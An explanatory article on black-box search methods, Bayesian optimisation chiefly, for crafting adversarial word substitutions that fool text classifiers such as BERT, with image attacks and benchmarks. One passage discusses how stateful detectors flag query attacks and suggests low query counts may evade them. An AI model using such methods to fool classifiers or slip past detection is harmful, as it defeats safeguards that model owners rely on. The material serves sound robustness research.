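# Bayesian optimisation for finding adversarial inputs to text and sequence models

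## The search problem and how Bayesian optimisation works

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or computation to evaluate. It fits a statistical model, which is quicker to evaluate, to the results so far and uses that model to choose the next input to try. Since about 2019, researchers have used it to find inputs on which a trained machine-learning model fails, with the trained model taking the place of the slow function.

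An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong although a person would still read it as before. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a software framework for testing models with such inputs, opens with the film review "Perfect performance by the actor". A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language network, labels the sentence positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" makes the same classifier label it negative, with a confidence that rounds to 100%. The classifier here is the victim model, the one whose failures the searcher wants to find.

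The clause about the person is essential. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a paper on how to judge adversarial texts, points out that anyone can change a sentiment classifier's answer by replacing "amazing" with "awful". The review is then negative, so the new answer is correct.

### What the searcher can see, and what a query costs

Whoever trained the classifier can inspect its weights and compute how each output depends on each input. An outsider can usually only send inputs and read outputs, which is called query-only or black-box access. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) gives the commercial language services of Google and Amazon as examples of systems with this restriction. Testers of large generative models often work under it too. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*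 (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) assumes black-box access because these models are costly to run and exposing their parameters is a security risk for their owners.

With query-only access, the victim model returns either a score for each class, such as 99% positive and 1% negative (score-based access), or just the predicted class (label-only access). Label-only attacks are much harder because the label stays the same until the text crosses the boundary between classes, whereas scores show whether a change has brought the text closer to it. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested both kinds of access on an image classifier, with the demanding goal of forcing one particular wrong class. With class probabilities, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label, it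 succeeded on 90% and needed a median of 2.7 million.

A model's owner can choose whether to return confidence scores or only labels. *TextDecepter* (2020), which describes a label-only attack on text classifiers, points out that a service can easily hide its scores. Lee, Moon and colleagues assume that the scores are visible, so their results may not hold for services that hide them.

Queries cost money and take time. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image-moderation service that charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so a million-query attack would cost about $2,400. At that price, their median score-based attack would cost about $22 and their median label-only attack about $6,500. Slow responses and rate limits can stop a search before the money runs out. Researchers therefore set a query budget, which *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial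 Attacks* (2020) defines as the maximum number of queries allowed per input, after which the attack counts as a failure.

Long searches are also easier to notice. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed that a service should examine sequences of queries instead of single ones, since existing attacks tended to send long runs of very similar inputs. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, added a check on the scores that the service returns. Scores for similar frames from a surveillance camera should be independent over time, whereas an attack uses earlier answers to pick each query, which makes its scores correlated. On image classifiers, their system reached a true positive rate of 1.00 against four known attacks, with a false positive rate of at most 0.06. The service's owner can then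 ban the accounts involved. None of the four attacks used Bayesian optimisation, and the inputs were images, so the figures do not transfer directly to text. But Bayesian optimisation also uses earlier answers to pick each query, so in principle it can be detected in the same way, and its best protection may be that it sends fewer queries.

### The search space and the attack score

Lee, Moon and colleagues state the problem for any sequence of discrete elements, which covers words in a text and amino acids in a protein alike. Write the original input as

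s = (w₁, w₂, …, wₗ)

where l is the number of elements. Each element wᵢ has a substitution set C(wᵢ), which holds the permitted replacements for that position and the original element itself. For words, the replacements might come from a thesaurus. The search space is the product of these sets,

C(w₁) × C(w₂) × … × C(wₗ)

so a candidate s′ takes one element from each set. The product grows very fast. The film-review sentences in their experiments average about 18 words. If every word had five options, an 18-word sentence would have 5¹⁸ variants, or nearly four trillion, of which only 72 differ from the original in a single word.

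To compare candidates the searcher needs a number that says how close each one comes to fooling the classifier. Let z(s′, y) be the score that the victim model gives to the true class y. The attack score is then

L(s′) = max { z(s′, y′) : y′ ≠ y } − z(s′, y)

L is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class. It is negative while the classifier is right, and the attack succeeds once L is at least zero. Lee, Moon and colleagues compute L from logits, the raw outputs that the network then converts into probabilities. The conversion keeps the classes in the same order, so probabilities give L the same sign. With probabilities, the review with "perfect" has L = 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, and the one with "spotless" has L close to +1.

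The searcher wants a high L, but also wants the altered text to stay close to the original. The usual measure of closeness is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. One of the reviews that Lee, Moon and colleagues attacked reads "suffers from a decided lack of creative storytelling". Their method turned it into "undergo from a decided dearth of creative storytelling", and a BERT classifier's output changed from negative to positive. Two of the eight words differ, so the Hamming distance is 2. The full problem is to minimise this distance subject to L(s′) ≥ 0. Lee, Moon and colleagues approach it in two stages, first maximising L until a candidate succeeds and then trying to reduce the distance.

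"Undergo from" is ungrammatical, but neither L nor the Hamming distance detects the error, because neither involves a human reader. Only the substitution sets protect the meaning and the grammar, so a search can preserve meaning and grammar no better than its substitution sets allow.

### Why gradients do not carry over

An attacker who has an image classifier's weights can compute a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel slightly to raise the score of a wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues showed that an attacker without the weights can estimate this gradient by querying the classifier. They add a faint random pattern to the image and query the classifier, then subtract the same pattern from the original image and query again. The difference between the two scores shows whether adding the pattern raises the wrong class's score. They average many patterns, each weighted by its score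 difference, to approximate the gradient, then move the image a short step along it.

Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. There is no word a hundredth of the way from "perfect" to "spotless", and the effect of that swap is a poor predictor of the effect of swapping in "flawless". The network does convert each word to a list of numbers, and gradients with respect to those numbers exist. But a small change to the numbers for "perfect" will generally not match any word, and someone with query-only access cannot enter numbers in any case. A person who holds the weights can still use gradients as a rough guide to which swaps look promising, as in HotFlip, one of the 16 attacks that Morris and colleagues re-implemented. Without the weights, an attacker has to search over combinations of words, and each evaluation of L requires a query.

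Morris and colleagues split any attack on text into four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method that decides which of those changes to query. Bayesian optimisation is a search method. It can use the same attack score and substitution sets as any other search method, which is necessary for a meaningful comparison of their query counts.

### The loop

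*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces the method to work by Kushner in 1964 and by Žilinskas and Močkus in the 1970s. Engineers have long used Bayesian optimisation to design systems where a single evaluation takes hours, and it became popular in machine learning after 2012 for tuning the settings of neural networks.

1. Query the victim model on a few candidates, usually random ones, and record L for each.
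2. Fit a surrogate model to all the records so far. The surrogate is a cheap probabilistic model of L: for any candidate, queried or not, it gives a predicted score and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Compute an acquisition function, a rule that turns the prediction and its uncertainty into a value for querying a candidate, and pick the candidate with the highest value.
4. Query the victim model on that candidate, add the result to the records, and go back to step 2.

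The loop ends when the budget runs out or, for an attacker, as soon as a candidate reaches L ≥ 0. The second and third steps use no queries because they run on the searcher's own computer, which can evaluate the surrogate on thousands of candidates for each one sent to the victim model. Greedy and evolutionary searches also learn from their queries, but they don't fit a model of L that could predict the score of an untried text.

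### The surrogate: a Gaussian process

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown scores of any set of candidates as a draw from a joint normal distribution, in which similar candidates have strongly correlated scores. A function called the kernel, k(s, s′), sets the strength of that correlation. The correlation falls with distance for numerical inputs, and for text it can fall with the number of word positions that differ, with each position weighted separately.

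Suppose the searcher has queried n candidates, s₁ to sₙ. Bayes' rule then gives a normal distribution for the score of any other candidate s, with mean and variance

μ(s) = m + k(s)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (v − m)

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(s)

- m is the prior mean, the score that the surrogate predicts before any query, often a single constant.
- v is the list of the n observed attack scores, and v − m shows how far each of them departed from the prior mean.
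- k(s) is the list of n kernel values between the new candidate s and each queried one. The raised T turns this column of numbers into a row so that the products are defined.
- K is the n-by-n table of kernel values between the queried candidates themselves.
- τ² is the variance of any noise in the scores, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A classifier that always returns the same score for the same text needs a τ² near zero.
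- k(s, s) is the variance before any query.

The mean starts from m and moves towards the scores of the queried texts that most resemble s. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap, so that two nearly identical queries count for little more than one. The variance is its prior value minus the part explained by the queries. The observed scores v do not appear in the second formula, so once the kernel is fixed, the remaining uncertainty depends on which texts the searcher has queried and not on their scores.

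For example, suppose the prior mean is −0.8, the prior standard deviation is 0.5, and the first query returns a noise-free score of L = −0.2, much better than expected. For a candidate whose score has a correlation of 0.9 with the queried candidate's score, the predicted mean rises to −0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.26 and the standard deviation drops to about 0.22. For a very different candidate, with a correlation of 0.1, the mean rises only to −0.74 and the standard deviation stays just below 0.5.

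The kernel has its own parameters, including the length-scales, which control how much a change at each position matters. Step 2 of the loop also estimates these parameters from the data, for example by choosing the values that make the observed scores most probable. Early in a search, when there are few scores, these estimates can be poor, and the predicted variances will then be wrong too.

### The choice of the next query: expected improvement

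Which of the two candidates should go to the victim model? The nearby one has the better predicted score. The distant one is more uncertain and might turn out far better than its mean. Expected improvement, the most common acquisition function, settles the matter with a thought experiment that Frazier sets out. Let L* be the best attack score so far, and suppose that one query remains. If the new candidate scores above L*, the searcher gains the difference. If it scores below, the searcher keeps L* and gains nothing. Expected improvement is the average of that gain over the surrogate's prediction:

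EI(s) = E[ max(L(s) − L*, 0) ]

Because the prediction is a normal distribution, the average has a closed form, which *Joint Parameter and State-Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on manufacturing, writes compactly:

EI(s) = σ(s) [ φ(η) + η Φ(η) ],  with η = (μ(s) − L*) / σ(s)

Here σ(s) is the predicted standard deviation, and η is the predicted gain over the best score, measured in standard deviations. φ(η) is the height of the standard bell curve at η. Φ(η) is the area under that curve to the left of η, which equals the probability that the candidate beats L*. Multiplied out, the formula has two terms. The first, (μ(s) − L*) Φ(η), rewards a high predicted score, and the second, σ(s) φ(η), rewards uncertainty. (The version printed in Frazier's tutorial agrees with this one only where μ(s) does not exceed L*.)

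In the example, L* is −0.2. The nearby candidate has an expected improvement of about 0.060 and the distant one about 0.035, so the search queries the nearby text first. Suppose further queries near it bring no progress and shrink its standard deviation to 0.05, while its mean stays at −0.26. Its expected improvement falls to about 0.003, and the search moves to the distant text without needing a separate rule for when to stop refining and start exploring.

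The rule has three known weaknesses. It is optimal when one query remains but, as Frazier notes, not obviously optimal when there are more. It also depends on the size of an improvement, while an attacker cares mainly about whether L crosses zero. Other acquisition functions balance the two differently. Third, its values can become too small to compute. *Unexpected Improvements to Expected Improvement for Bayesian Optimization* (Ament, Daulton and colleagues, 2023) calls expected improvement "arguably the most popular" acquisition function but reports that its values vanish in many regions, generally more so as observations and dimensions increase. At η = −40, for instance, double-precision arithmetic returns exactly zero, so the searcher cannot rank many of the poor candidates. Working with the logarithm of expected improvement avoids this problem.

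### Two costs

Frazier describes the method as best suited to continuous problems with fewer than 20 dimensions and a budget of a few hundred evaluations. Text problems can fit that budget, but text is discrete and usually has too many dimensions, since each position in a sequence counts as one. In the data that Lee, Moon and colleagues used, only the film-review sentences average fewer than 20 words, at 18. News items average 39 words, restaurant reviews 136, longer film reviews about 243, and the proteins 411 amino acids.

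A surrogate predicts well only near texts already tried, and the number of queries needed to cover the space grows exponentially with its dimension, which here is the number of positions in the text. With 400 positions and a few hundred queries, almost every candidate is far from any text already tried. The surrogate then returns something close to its prior mean and variance nearly everywhere, so the acquisition function gives most candidates similar scores and provides little guidance on which to try next.

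The other problem is computing time. Fitting a Gaussian process exactly requires inverting the n-by-n matrix K + τ²I, and the work grows with the cube of n, so ten times as many observations need a thousand times as much computation. A search that refits after every query repeats this work at each step. With 200 observations, the time is negligible. Lee, Lee and colleagues, who look for many failures of one generative model instead of a single adversarial example, allow 20,000 queries in one experiment, and an exact fit to that many records would take a million times as much work as a fit to 200. A long text makes both problems worse, since it calls for more queries and each additional query slows the next fit.

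## Greedy, evolutionary and random search on text

Greedy, evolutionary and random searches avoid both of these drawbacks because they fit no surrogate. They choose each query by applying a simple rule to the scores already returned. They are the standard gradient-free methods for searching text, meaning that they use output values but no gradients. A surrogate is worth fitting only if it finds adversarial examples with fewer queries than these methods need.

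Besides the number of queries, the comparisons use attack success rate and modification rate. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the search finds an adversarial example. The modification rate is the share of positions changed in those examples.

### Greedy search

A greedy search changes one word at a time, keeps the best change it finds, and does not revisit earlier changes. The main design choice is the order of the words, since a search that starts with the influential words usually has to change fewer words.

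*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which deletes each word in turn, queries the victim model on the remaining text, and ranks the words by how far the true class's score falls. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it finds up to 50 synonyms using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. It drops synonyms that have a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much according to a sentence encoder, a network that turns whole sentences into such lists. It then queries the model with each remaining synonym in place. If any of them changes the predicted class, the search ends with the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the synonym that lowers the true class's score most, if any lowers it, and moves on to the next word.

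TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on film reviews averaging 20 words from 86.0% to 11.5%, using an average of 166 queries per review. It used 4,403 queries per article on news articles averaging 885 words, about 27 times as many queries for text 44 times as long.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced PWWS, which takes its synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and ranks words by two quantities. One is the word's saliency Sᵢ, the drop in the true class's score when a marker for an unknown word takes its place. The other is ΔPᵢ, the drop that the word's best synonym causes. To find it, PWWS queries every synonym of every word, one swap at a time, in the original text. The priority of word i is

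Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

where softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that sum to one. PWWS then puts in the chosen synonyms in order of H until the class changes. It has picked all of them before it makes the first change, so it cannot adapt a later choice to an earlier one, as TextFooler does.

On long film reviews, PWWS reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% by changing 3.81% of the words. Applying the same synonym rule in reading order, instead of ranking the words first, reduced accuracy to 10.00% but changed 15.06% of the words. The ranking therefore helped mainly by reducing the number of words changed.

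Both attacks spend queries on ranking before they change anything for good. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, reduced that expense with two devices. The first is an attention model, a separate classifier that assigns each word a weight as it reads. The attacker trains it on other data (restaurant reviews for an attack on film reviews, and the reverse), and it scores every word without a query to the victim model. The second is locality-sensitive hashing, from which the attack takes the name LSH:

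1. For one position, write out the text with each permitted synonym in place, and turn each version into a list of numbers with a sentence encoder.
2. Draw five random directions and note on which side of each direction a version falls. Versions with the same five answers go into the same bucket.
3. Query one randomly chosen version from each bucket, and take the largest drop in the true class's score as the score of that position.

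The attack multiplies this score by the attention weight to rank the positions, then substitutes words much as TextFooler does. The hashing and a Gaussian process kernel both rely on the assumption that near-identical sentences get near-identical scores. But the attack uses this assumption only to skip duplicates, and it does not update its attention model with the query results.

Against BERT on long film reviews, with the same substitution sets, LSH needed an average of 563 queries and PWWS needed 1,584. LSH succeeded slightly less often (96.4% against 97.5%) and changed more words (7.5% against 5.2%). When Maheshwary and colleagues ran their attack with the words in random order, it needed only 508 queries, but its success rate fell to 90.5% and its modification rate rose to 13.3%.

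### What one greedy pass gives up

A 20-word sentence with five options per word, including the original, has a product space of 5²⁰ sequences, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. A TextFooler pass queries at most 81 of them, the original sentence plus four alternatives at each of the 20 positions. It also makes 20 ranking queries, but those texts are each missing a word and so lie outside the space. PWWS queries at most 100 sequences in the space, because it also tries up to 19 texts that combine two or more of its chosen synonyms.

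TextFooler's greedy pass can miss swaps that work only together. Suppose the original sentence has an attack score of L = −0.60. One swap alone gives −0.65, another alone gives −0.62, and the two together give +0.10, which would fool the classifier. TextFooler tests the first swap and rejects it because it lowers the score. It then tests the second swap with the first word unchanged and rejects it for the same reason.

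But because greedy search visits few sequences, the whole attempt takes at most 101 queries. A fuller greedy search, which tests every swap at every remaining position before each change, would need up to 840 on the same sentence, and it would still miss the pair if some other swap looked better at each step. Whether a more thorough search is worth the extra queries depends on how often such pairs decide the outcome.

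### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary methods keep many candidate texts at once and mix them. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma et al., 2018) uses a genetic algorithm with a population of 60 altered copies of the original text. To make each copy, the algorithm picks a word at random, finds up to eight close neighbours in an embedding space, and uses a language model to discard those that fit the context badly. It then queries the model under attack with each remaining substitute, at most four, and keeps the one that most raises the score of the target class.

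In each generation, the best text survives unchanged. For every other place in the population, the algorithm draws two parents, favouring those with high scores, builds a child by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, and then mutates the child. The search stops when a text fools the classifier or after 20 generations. Unlike a single greedy pass, this method can combine swaps found in separate lineages and can restore an original word from one parent. However, it needs many queries, roughly 5,000 for a full run at four per mutation.

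Alzantot and colleagues reported that their genetic algorithm fooled a recurrent network on 97% of film reviews. A greedy baseline that used the same mutation step without a population succeeded on 52%. Because that baseline picks the words to replace at random, the gap does not show how the genetic algorithm would compare with a greedy search that ranks the words properly.

Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) changes candidates by copying from the best ones found so far instead of breeding them. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) adapted it from continuous problems to text. Each of 60 particles is a candidate text that starts as the original with one word changed. The algorithm stores the best text each particle has reached and the best that any particle has reached. At every step, a particle may copy some words from its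 own best text and then some from the shared best. Each word position has a velocity, a number that sets the probability of copying there. Early on, particles mostly follow their own best texts, which spreads the search out, and later they gather around the shared best. Throughout the search, texts can also mutate at random, with a probability that falls as they move away from the original and reaches zero once half the words differ.

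Zang and colleagues changed the substitution sets as well. They used HowNet, a database that labels words with basic units of meaning, and allowed words with matching labels to replace each other. On short film reviews, this gave about 11 substitutes per word, where WordNet gave about three. Because they also ran the combinations separately, the two effects can be told apart:

| Attack success rate, short film reviews | Recurrent network | BERT |
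|---|---|---|
| WordNet, greedy search | 73.3% | 64.6% |
| WordNet, PSO | 79.2% | 80.9% |
| HowNet, greedy search | 87.7% | 74.8% |
| HowNet, PSO | 93.8% | 91.2% |

The better search contributed more than the larger sets against BERT, but against the recurrent network the larger sets contributed more than twice as much as the search. Some of these successes are not real adversarial examples. Human annotators agreed with the original label on 72% of a sample of the HowNet and PSO texts made against BERT, compared with 90% for unaltered reviews.

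*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents a genetic attack that picks words at random and uses word embeddings to keep replacements close in meaning. The paper reports that this attack reduces accuracy more than other state-of-the-art attacks do.

### Random search

The simplest search rule comes from work on images. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses a form of random search that dates back to Rastrigin in 1963. The attack repeatedly proposes a random change to the image, queries the classifier, and keeps the change only if the attack score improves. Each proposal requires one query, and the attack stores only the current image and its score.

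The performance of random search depends mostly on how it draws its proposals. Square Attack recolours a square patch at a random place in the image and shrinks the patch on a fixed schedule as the search proceeds. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best comparable earlier attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues remark that attacks based on Bayesian optimisation are competitive only when the number of queries is low.

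On text, the same rule would pick a random position and a random substitute, and keep the swap if L rises. It can revisit a position, so an early choice is not final. If it proposed one swap at a time, it would still miss the pair described above, because each swap makes the score worse by itself. Proposing two at a time could find the pair, but only one of the 3,040 possible two-word changes to the 20-word sentence is the right one.

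### The 2020 benchmark

Many early papers introduced a new search method and new substitution sets together, then compared the combination with older attacks. Jin and colleagues, for example, compared TextFooler with the genetic algorithm, although the two filter their candidates differently. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) set out to separate the effect of the search method from that of the other parts of the attack.

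They used three fixed search spaces, each with its own source of synonyms (word embeddings, HowNet or WordNet) and its own rules on similarity and part of speech. In each space they ran every method with the same scoring function against the same victim models, a BERT classifier and a recurrent network. The texts were short film reviews, longer restaurant reviews from Yelp and, for BERT only, pairs of sentences whose logical relation the model had to judge. No method could change a word more than once, except when the population methods swapped words between texts.

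The methods were greedy search, beam search, greedy search with several word rankings, the genetic algorithm and PSO. Greedy search here means the fuller kind, which tests every remaining swap before each change. Beam search does the same but carries forward the best four or eight texts instead of one. These are the results for BERT with WordNet synonyms and no limit on queries, with the average number of queries per successful attack:

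| Search method | Short film reviews: success | Queries | Yelp reviews: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 53.4% | 24 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 54.0% | 40 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy, PWWS ranking | 58.2% | 71 | 58.2% | 395 |
| Full greedy | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, eight texts | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
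| PSO | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

On the Yelp reviews, PSO found about 38% more adversarial examples than greedy search that ranked words by deletion, but used over 120 times as many queries for each. Across the whole benchmark, leaving out one extreme case, PSO used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search for a success rate 1.2% higher. The genetic algorithm needed more queries than beam search that kept eight texts at each step in 11 of the 15 combinations of model, data and search space, and had a higher success rate in one. Greedy search with the PWWS ranking used more queries than full greedy search in 8 of the 15 combinations, and its average success rate was lower.

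The choice of search space affected the success rate more than the choice of search method. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, full greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of texts in the embedding space and 93.2% in the HowNet space. Within the embedding space, the best and worst methods were only 17 points apart.

Yoo and colleagues also compared the methods under fixed query budgets. On both kinds of review, ranked greedy search did best at small budgets, full greedy and beam search overtook it as the budget grew, and the two evolutionary methods lagged behind. They recommended beam search for texts of a sentence or two, ranked greedy search for longer ones, and beam search or PSO when the number of queries is not a concern. They also suggested that attacks on networks like BERT may be approximately submodular, meaning that a swap gains less the more swaps the text already contains. If so, pairs of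 swaps that work only together are uncommon, and greedy search misses less than the size of the search space suggests.

Bayesian optimisation was not among the methods compared, and the Blockwise Bayesian Attack, the main Bayesian method for word substitution, came out two years later. The victim models are also old now, so the rankings are best read as a record of the field in 2020. The query counts still suggest where a surrogate could help. On short reviews, full greedy search needs only about 70 queries, so a surrogate could save few. On the Yelp reviews, each of PSO's extra successes took thousands of queries, and a method that found them with a few hundred each would be a clear advance.

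### Attacks that see only the label

All these methods need the classifier's scores, because a single swap rarely changes the label. With only labels, ranking words by the effect of deleting them would leave almost all of them tied, and a rule that accepts only improvements would have nothing to accept. Label-only attacks instead replace words at random until the text fools the classifier, however clumsy the result, and then move the text back towards the original while checking that it still fools the classifier.

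The problem then takes a different form. With y for the true class and f(s′) for the label that the victim model returns, the searcher wants to

maximise Sim(s, s′) subject to f(s′) ≠ y

where Sim measures how close the altered text s′ is in meaning to the original s. A sentence encoder on the searcher's own computer can calculate Sim, so the objective costs no queries. Only the constraint does, and each query answers it with a yes or a no.

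*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) starts by substituting random synonyms at up to 30% of the positions. It ranks the changed words by how much similarity restoring each original would recover, then restores the originals in that order until the next one would bring back the correct label. A genetic algorithm then takes the resulting text as its starting point. TextHoaxer (2022) replaces the genetic algorithm's population with a matrix that represents the word changes as shifts in a word-embedding space. It improves the matrix step by step along estimated gradients, using an objective that favours high similarity, small shifts and few changed words. In *HQA-Attack* (2023), Liu, Xu and colleagues say that TextHoaxer finds suitable texts on a tight query budget, but argue that inaccurate gradient estimates still waste some of the queries.

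Their own attack repeats two steps. The first restores original words one at a time, each time choosing the word that leaves the text most similar to the original while still misclassified. It recalculates the similarities after each restoration, because every restored word changes them, and stops when restoring any remaining word would make the attack fail. If ten words differ at the start, this step takes at most 55 queries.

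The second step improves the words that have to stay changed. Testing every synonym would take too many queries, so for each position HQA-Attack draws a few at random and keeps the most similar one that still fools the classifier. It then compares that word with some of its own synonyms, which requires no queries, to estimate which direction in the embedding space raises similarity. Finally, among the permitted synonyms that keep the label wrong, it picks the one furthest along that direction.

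Since the starting text already fools the classifier, Liu and colleagues judged the attacks by the quality of the final text instead of the success rate. They used 1,000 test texts from each of eight datasets, and also attacked commercial language services from Google and Alibaba. With the same query budget for every method, HQA-Attack's texts were closer in meaning to the originals and changed fewer words than those from TextHoaxer, LeapAttack (another method based on estimated gradients) and the 2020 genetic attack.

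## First uses against image and graph classifiers

The first attacks that used Bayesian optimisation changed numerical inputs rather than words. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) traces them to Suya and colleagues, who attacked spam classifiers in 2017. Shukla, Willmott and colleagues point out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) that the spam classifier had only 57 input features, whereas a 299 by 299 pixel colour photograph has 268,203, far more than the 20 or so dimensions that suit the method. Attacks on images therefore had to start by shrinking the search space.

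### Coarse patterns in place of pixels

Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and Shukla and colleagues found that the changes that fool a classifier can be similar from pixel to pixel too. Their attack therefore searches over small grids of numbers:

1. Pick a small grid, for example 18 by 18 for each of the three colour channels, which makes 972 numbers.
2. Enlarge it to the size of the image by turning each number into a block of identical pixels.
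3. Cap every change at 0.05, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, add the result to the image and query the classifier.
4. Fit a Gaussian process to the small grids and their attack scores, and use expected improvement to pick the next grid.

They tested the attack on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 200 queries per image. The table gives the attack success rate on three networks, with the average number of queries per success in brackets. Parsimonious is a local search over coarse patterns, and Bandits-TD estimates gradients from queries.

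| Victim model | Bayesian attack | Parsimonious | Bandits-TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 74.2% (17) | 72.3% (79) | 56.6% (44) |
| Inception-v3 | 81.6% (13) | 70.8% (80) | 66.4% (40) |
| VGG16-bn | 63.0% (22) | 60.2% (84) | 62.1% (45) |

The Bayesian attack used far fewer queries, but the surrogate may have contributed little to this. The attack always begins with five random grids, and the median number of queries per success was 6 on all three networks, so at least half of the successes needed no more than one query chosen by the surrogate. For those images, almost any coarse pattern may have been enough. Shukla and colleagues did not run the obvious check, a comparison with random grids of the same size. With more than 1,000 queries, both Parsimonious and Bandits-TD did better than the Bayesian attack.

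On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, searching grids of 16 to 256 numbers worked better than searching all 784 pixels, but a grid of nine was too coarse. Shukla and colleagues tuned the grid size in advance on separate images. Ru, Cobb and colleagues (2020), in *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack*, found that the best size differs from image to image, and set it during the attack using the queries already made.

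For each possible size d, their attack converts the patterns it has already queried to that size, fits a Gaussian process to them, and calculates how probable the observed scores D are under that surrogate. By Bayes' rule,

p(d | D) ∝ p(D | d) × p(d)

and if every size is equally likely beforehand, the best choice is the one with the highest p(D | d). The calculation costs no queries, since it reuses old ones. The attack repeats it every 40 queries.

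A second version of the attack keeps the size fixed and simplifies the surrogate instead. It splits the numbers in the grid into separate groups and assumes that the attack score is a sum of functions, one for each group. With δ for the whole grid and δⱼ for the numbers in group j, the kernel becomes a sum as well:

k(δ, δ′) = k₁(δ₁, δ′₁) + k₂(δ₂, δ′₂) + … + kₘ(δₘ, δ′ₘ)

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the grid has 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, which the attack splits into 12 groups of 49. Two patterns that agree in one group now have correlated scores even if they differ everywhere else, so each query informs the surrogate's predictions for many more patterns. However, the surrogate cannot represent an effect that depends on a combination of numbers from different groups. Nobody knows the right groups beforehand, so the attack tries 20 random splits and keeps the one that makes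 the observed scores most probable.

Ru and colleagues pursued the harder goal of making the classifier predict a particular wrong class. They allowed 1,000 queries per attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on ImageNet. The table shows success rates, with the median number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive Gaussian process | 97% (46) | 87% (154) | 60% (1,247) |
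| Gaussian process, learned grid size | 98% (75) | 87% (159) | 32% (922) |
| Plain Gaussian process | 82% (42) | 72% (141) | 16% (1,113) |
| GenAttack (genetic algorithm) | 92% (146) | 68% (246) | 12% (1,354) |
| AutoZOOM (gradient estimation) | 99% (229) | 38% (102) | 2% (1,451) |

The medians count only successful attacks, which makes a method that succeeds only on easy images, such as AutoZOOM on CIFAR-10, look better than it is. Ru and colleagues also measured how many queries the other methods needed to match the best Bayesian success rate. To reach 60% on ImageNet, GenAttack needed 4,711 queries and AutoZOOM 19,451, compared with 1,985 for the additive version. On MNIST, AutoZOOM reached 98% within about 800 queries, slightly fewer than the 833 for the Bayesian attack, but it could exceed the limit on some pixels.

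The ImageNet column covers only 50 attacks, but the differences are large. The genetic algorithm succeeded on six images, the plain Gaussian process on eight and the additive version on 30. With thousands of numbers to search, a surrogate made little difference unless its structure suited the problem.

### When the classifier returns only a label

An attacker who sees only labels cannot compute the attack score L. Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes*, replace it with an objective that is −1 while the classifier is right and 0 once it is wrong. The attack stops at the first 0, so the surrogate is fitted only to scores of −1, which give no information about which patterns come closer to fooling the classifier.

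The surrogate still supplies a useful signal, because its variance depends on where the searcher has queried and not on the answers. Suppose that the predicted mean is −1 everywhere, which is also the best score so far. Then η = 0 in the formula for expected improvement, and only the uncertainty remains:

EI(s) = σ(s) φ(0) ≈ 0.4 σ(s)

The search therefore queries whichever pattern it is most uncertain about, usually one far from all earlier queries. Shukla and colleagues say the method still works because it does not waste queries on patterns close to ones that have already failed. But it also cannot concentrate its queries on a promising region, so adversarial patterns have to be fairly common in the space. Their MNIST results fit this account. With 1,000 queries and the same limit on pixel changes, the attack succeeded on 90% of images when any wrong class counted, and on 26% when the classifier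 had to output a particular wrong class.

On ImageNet, the label-only attack fooled ResNet50 on 67% of images with an average of 46 queries per success. Sign-OPT, an earlier attack that looks for the direction in which the class boundary is nearest, succeeded on 10% of images and averaged 660 queries.

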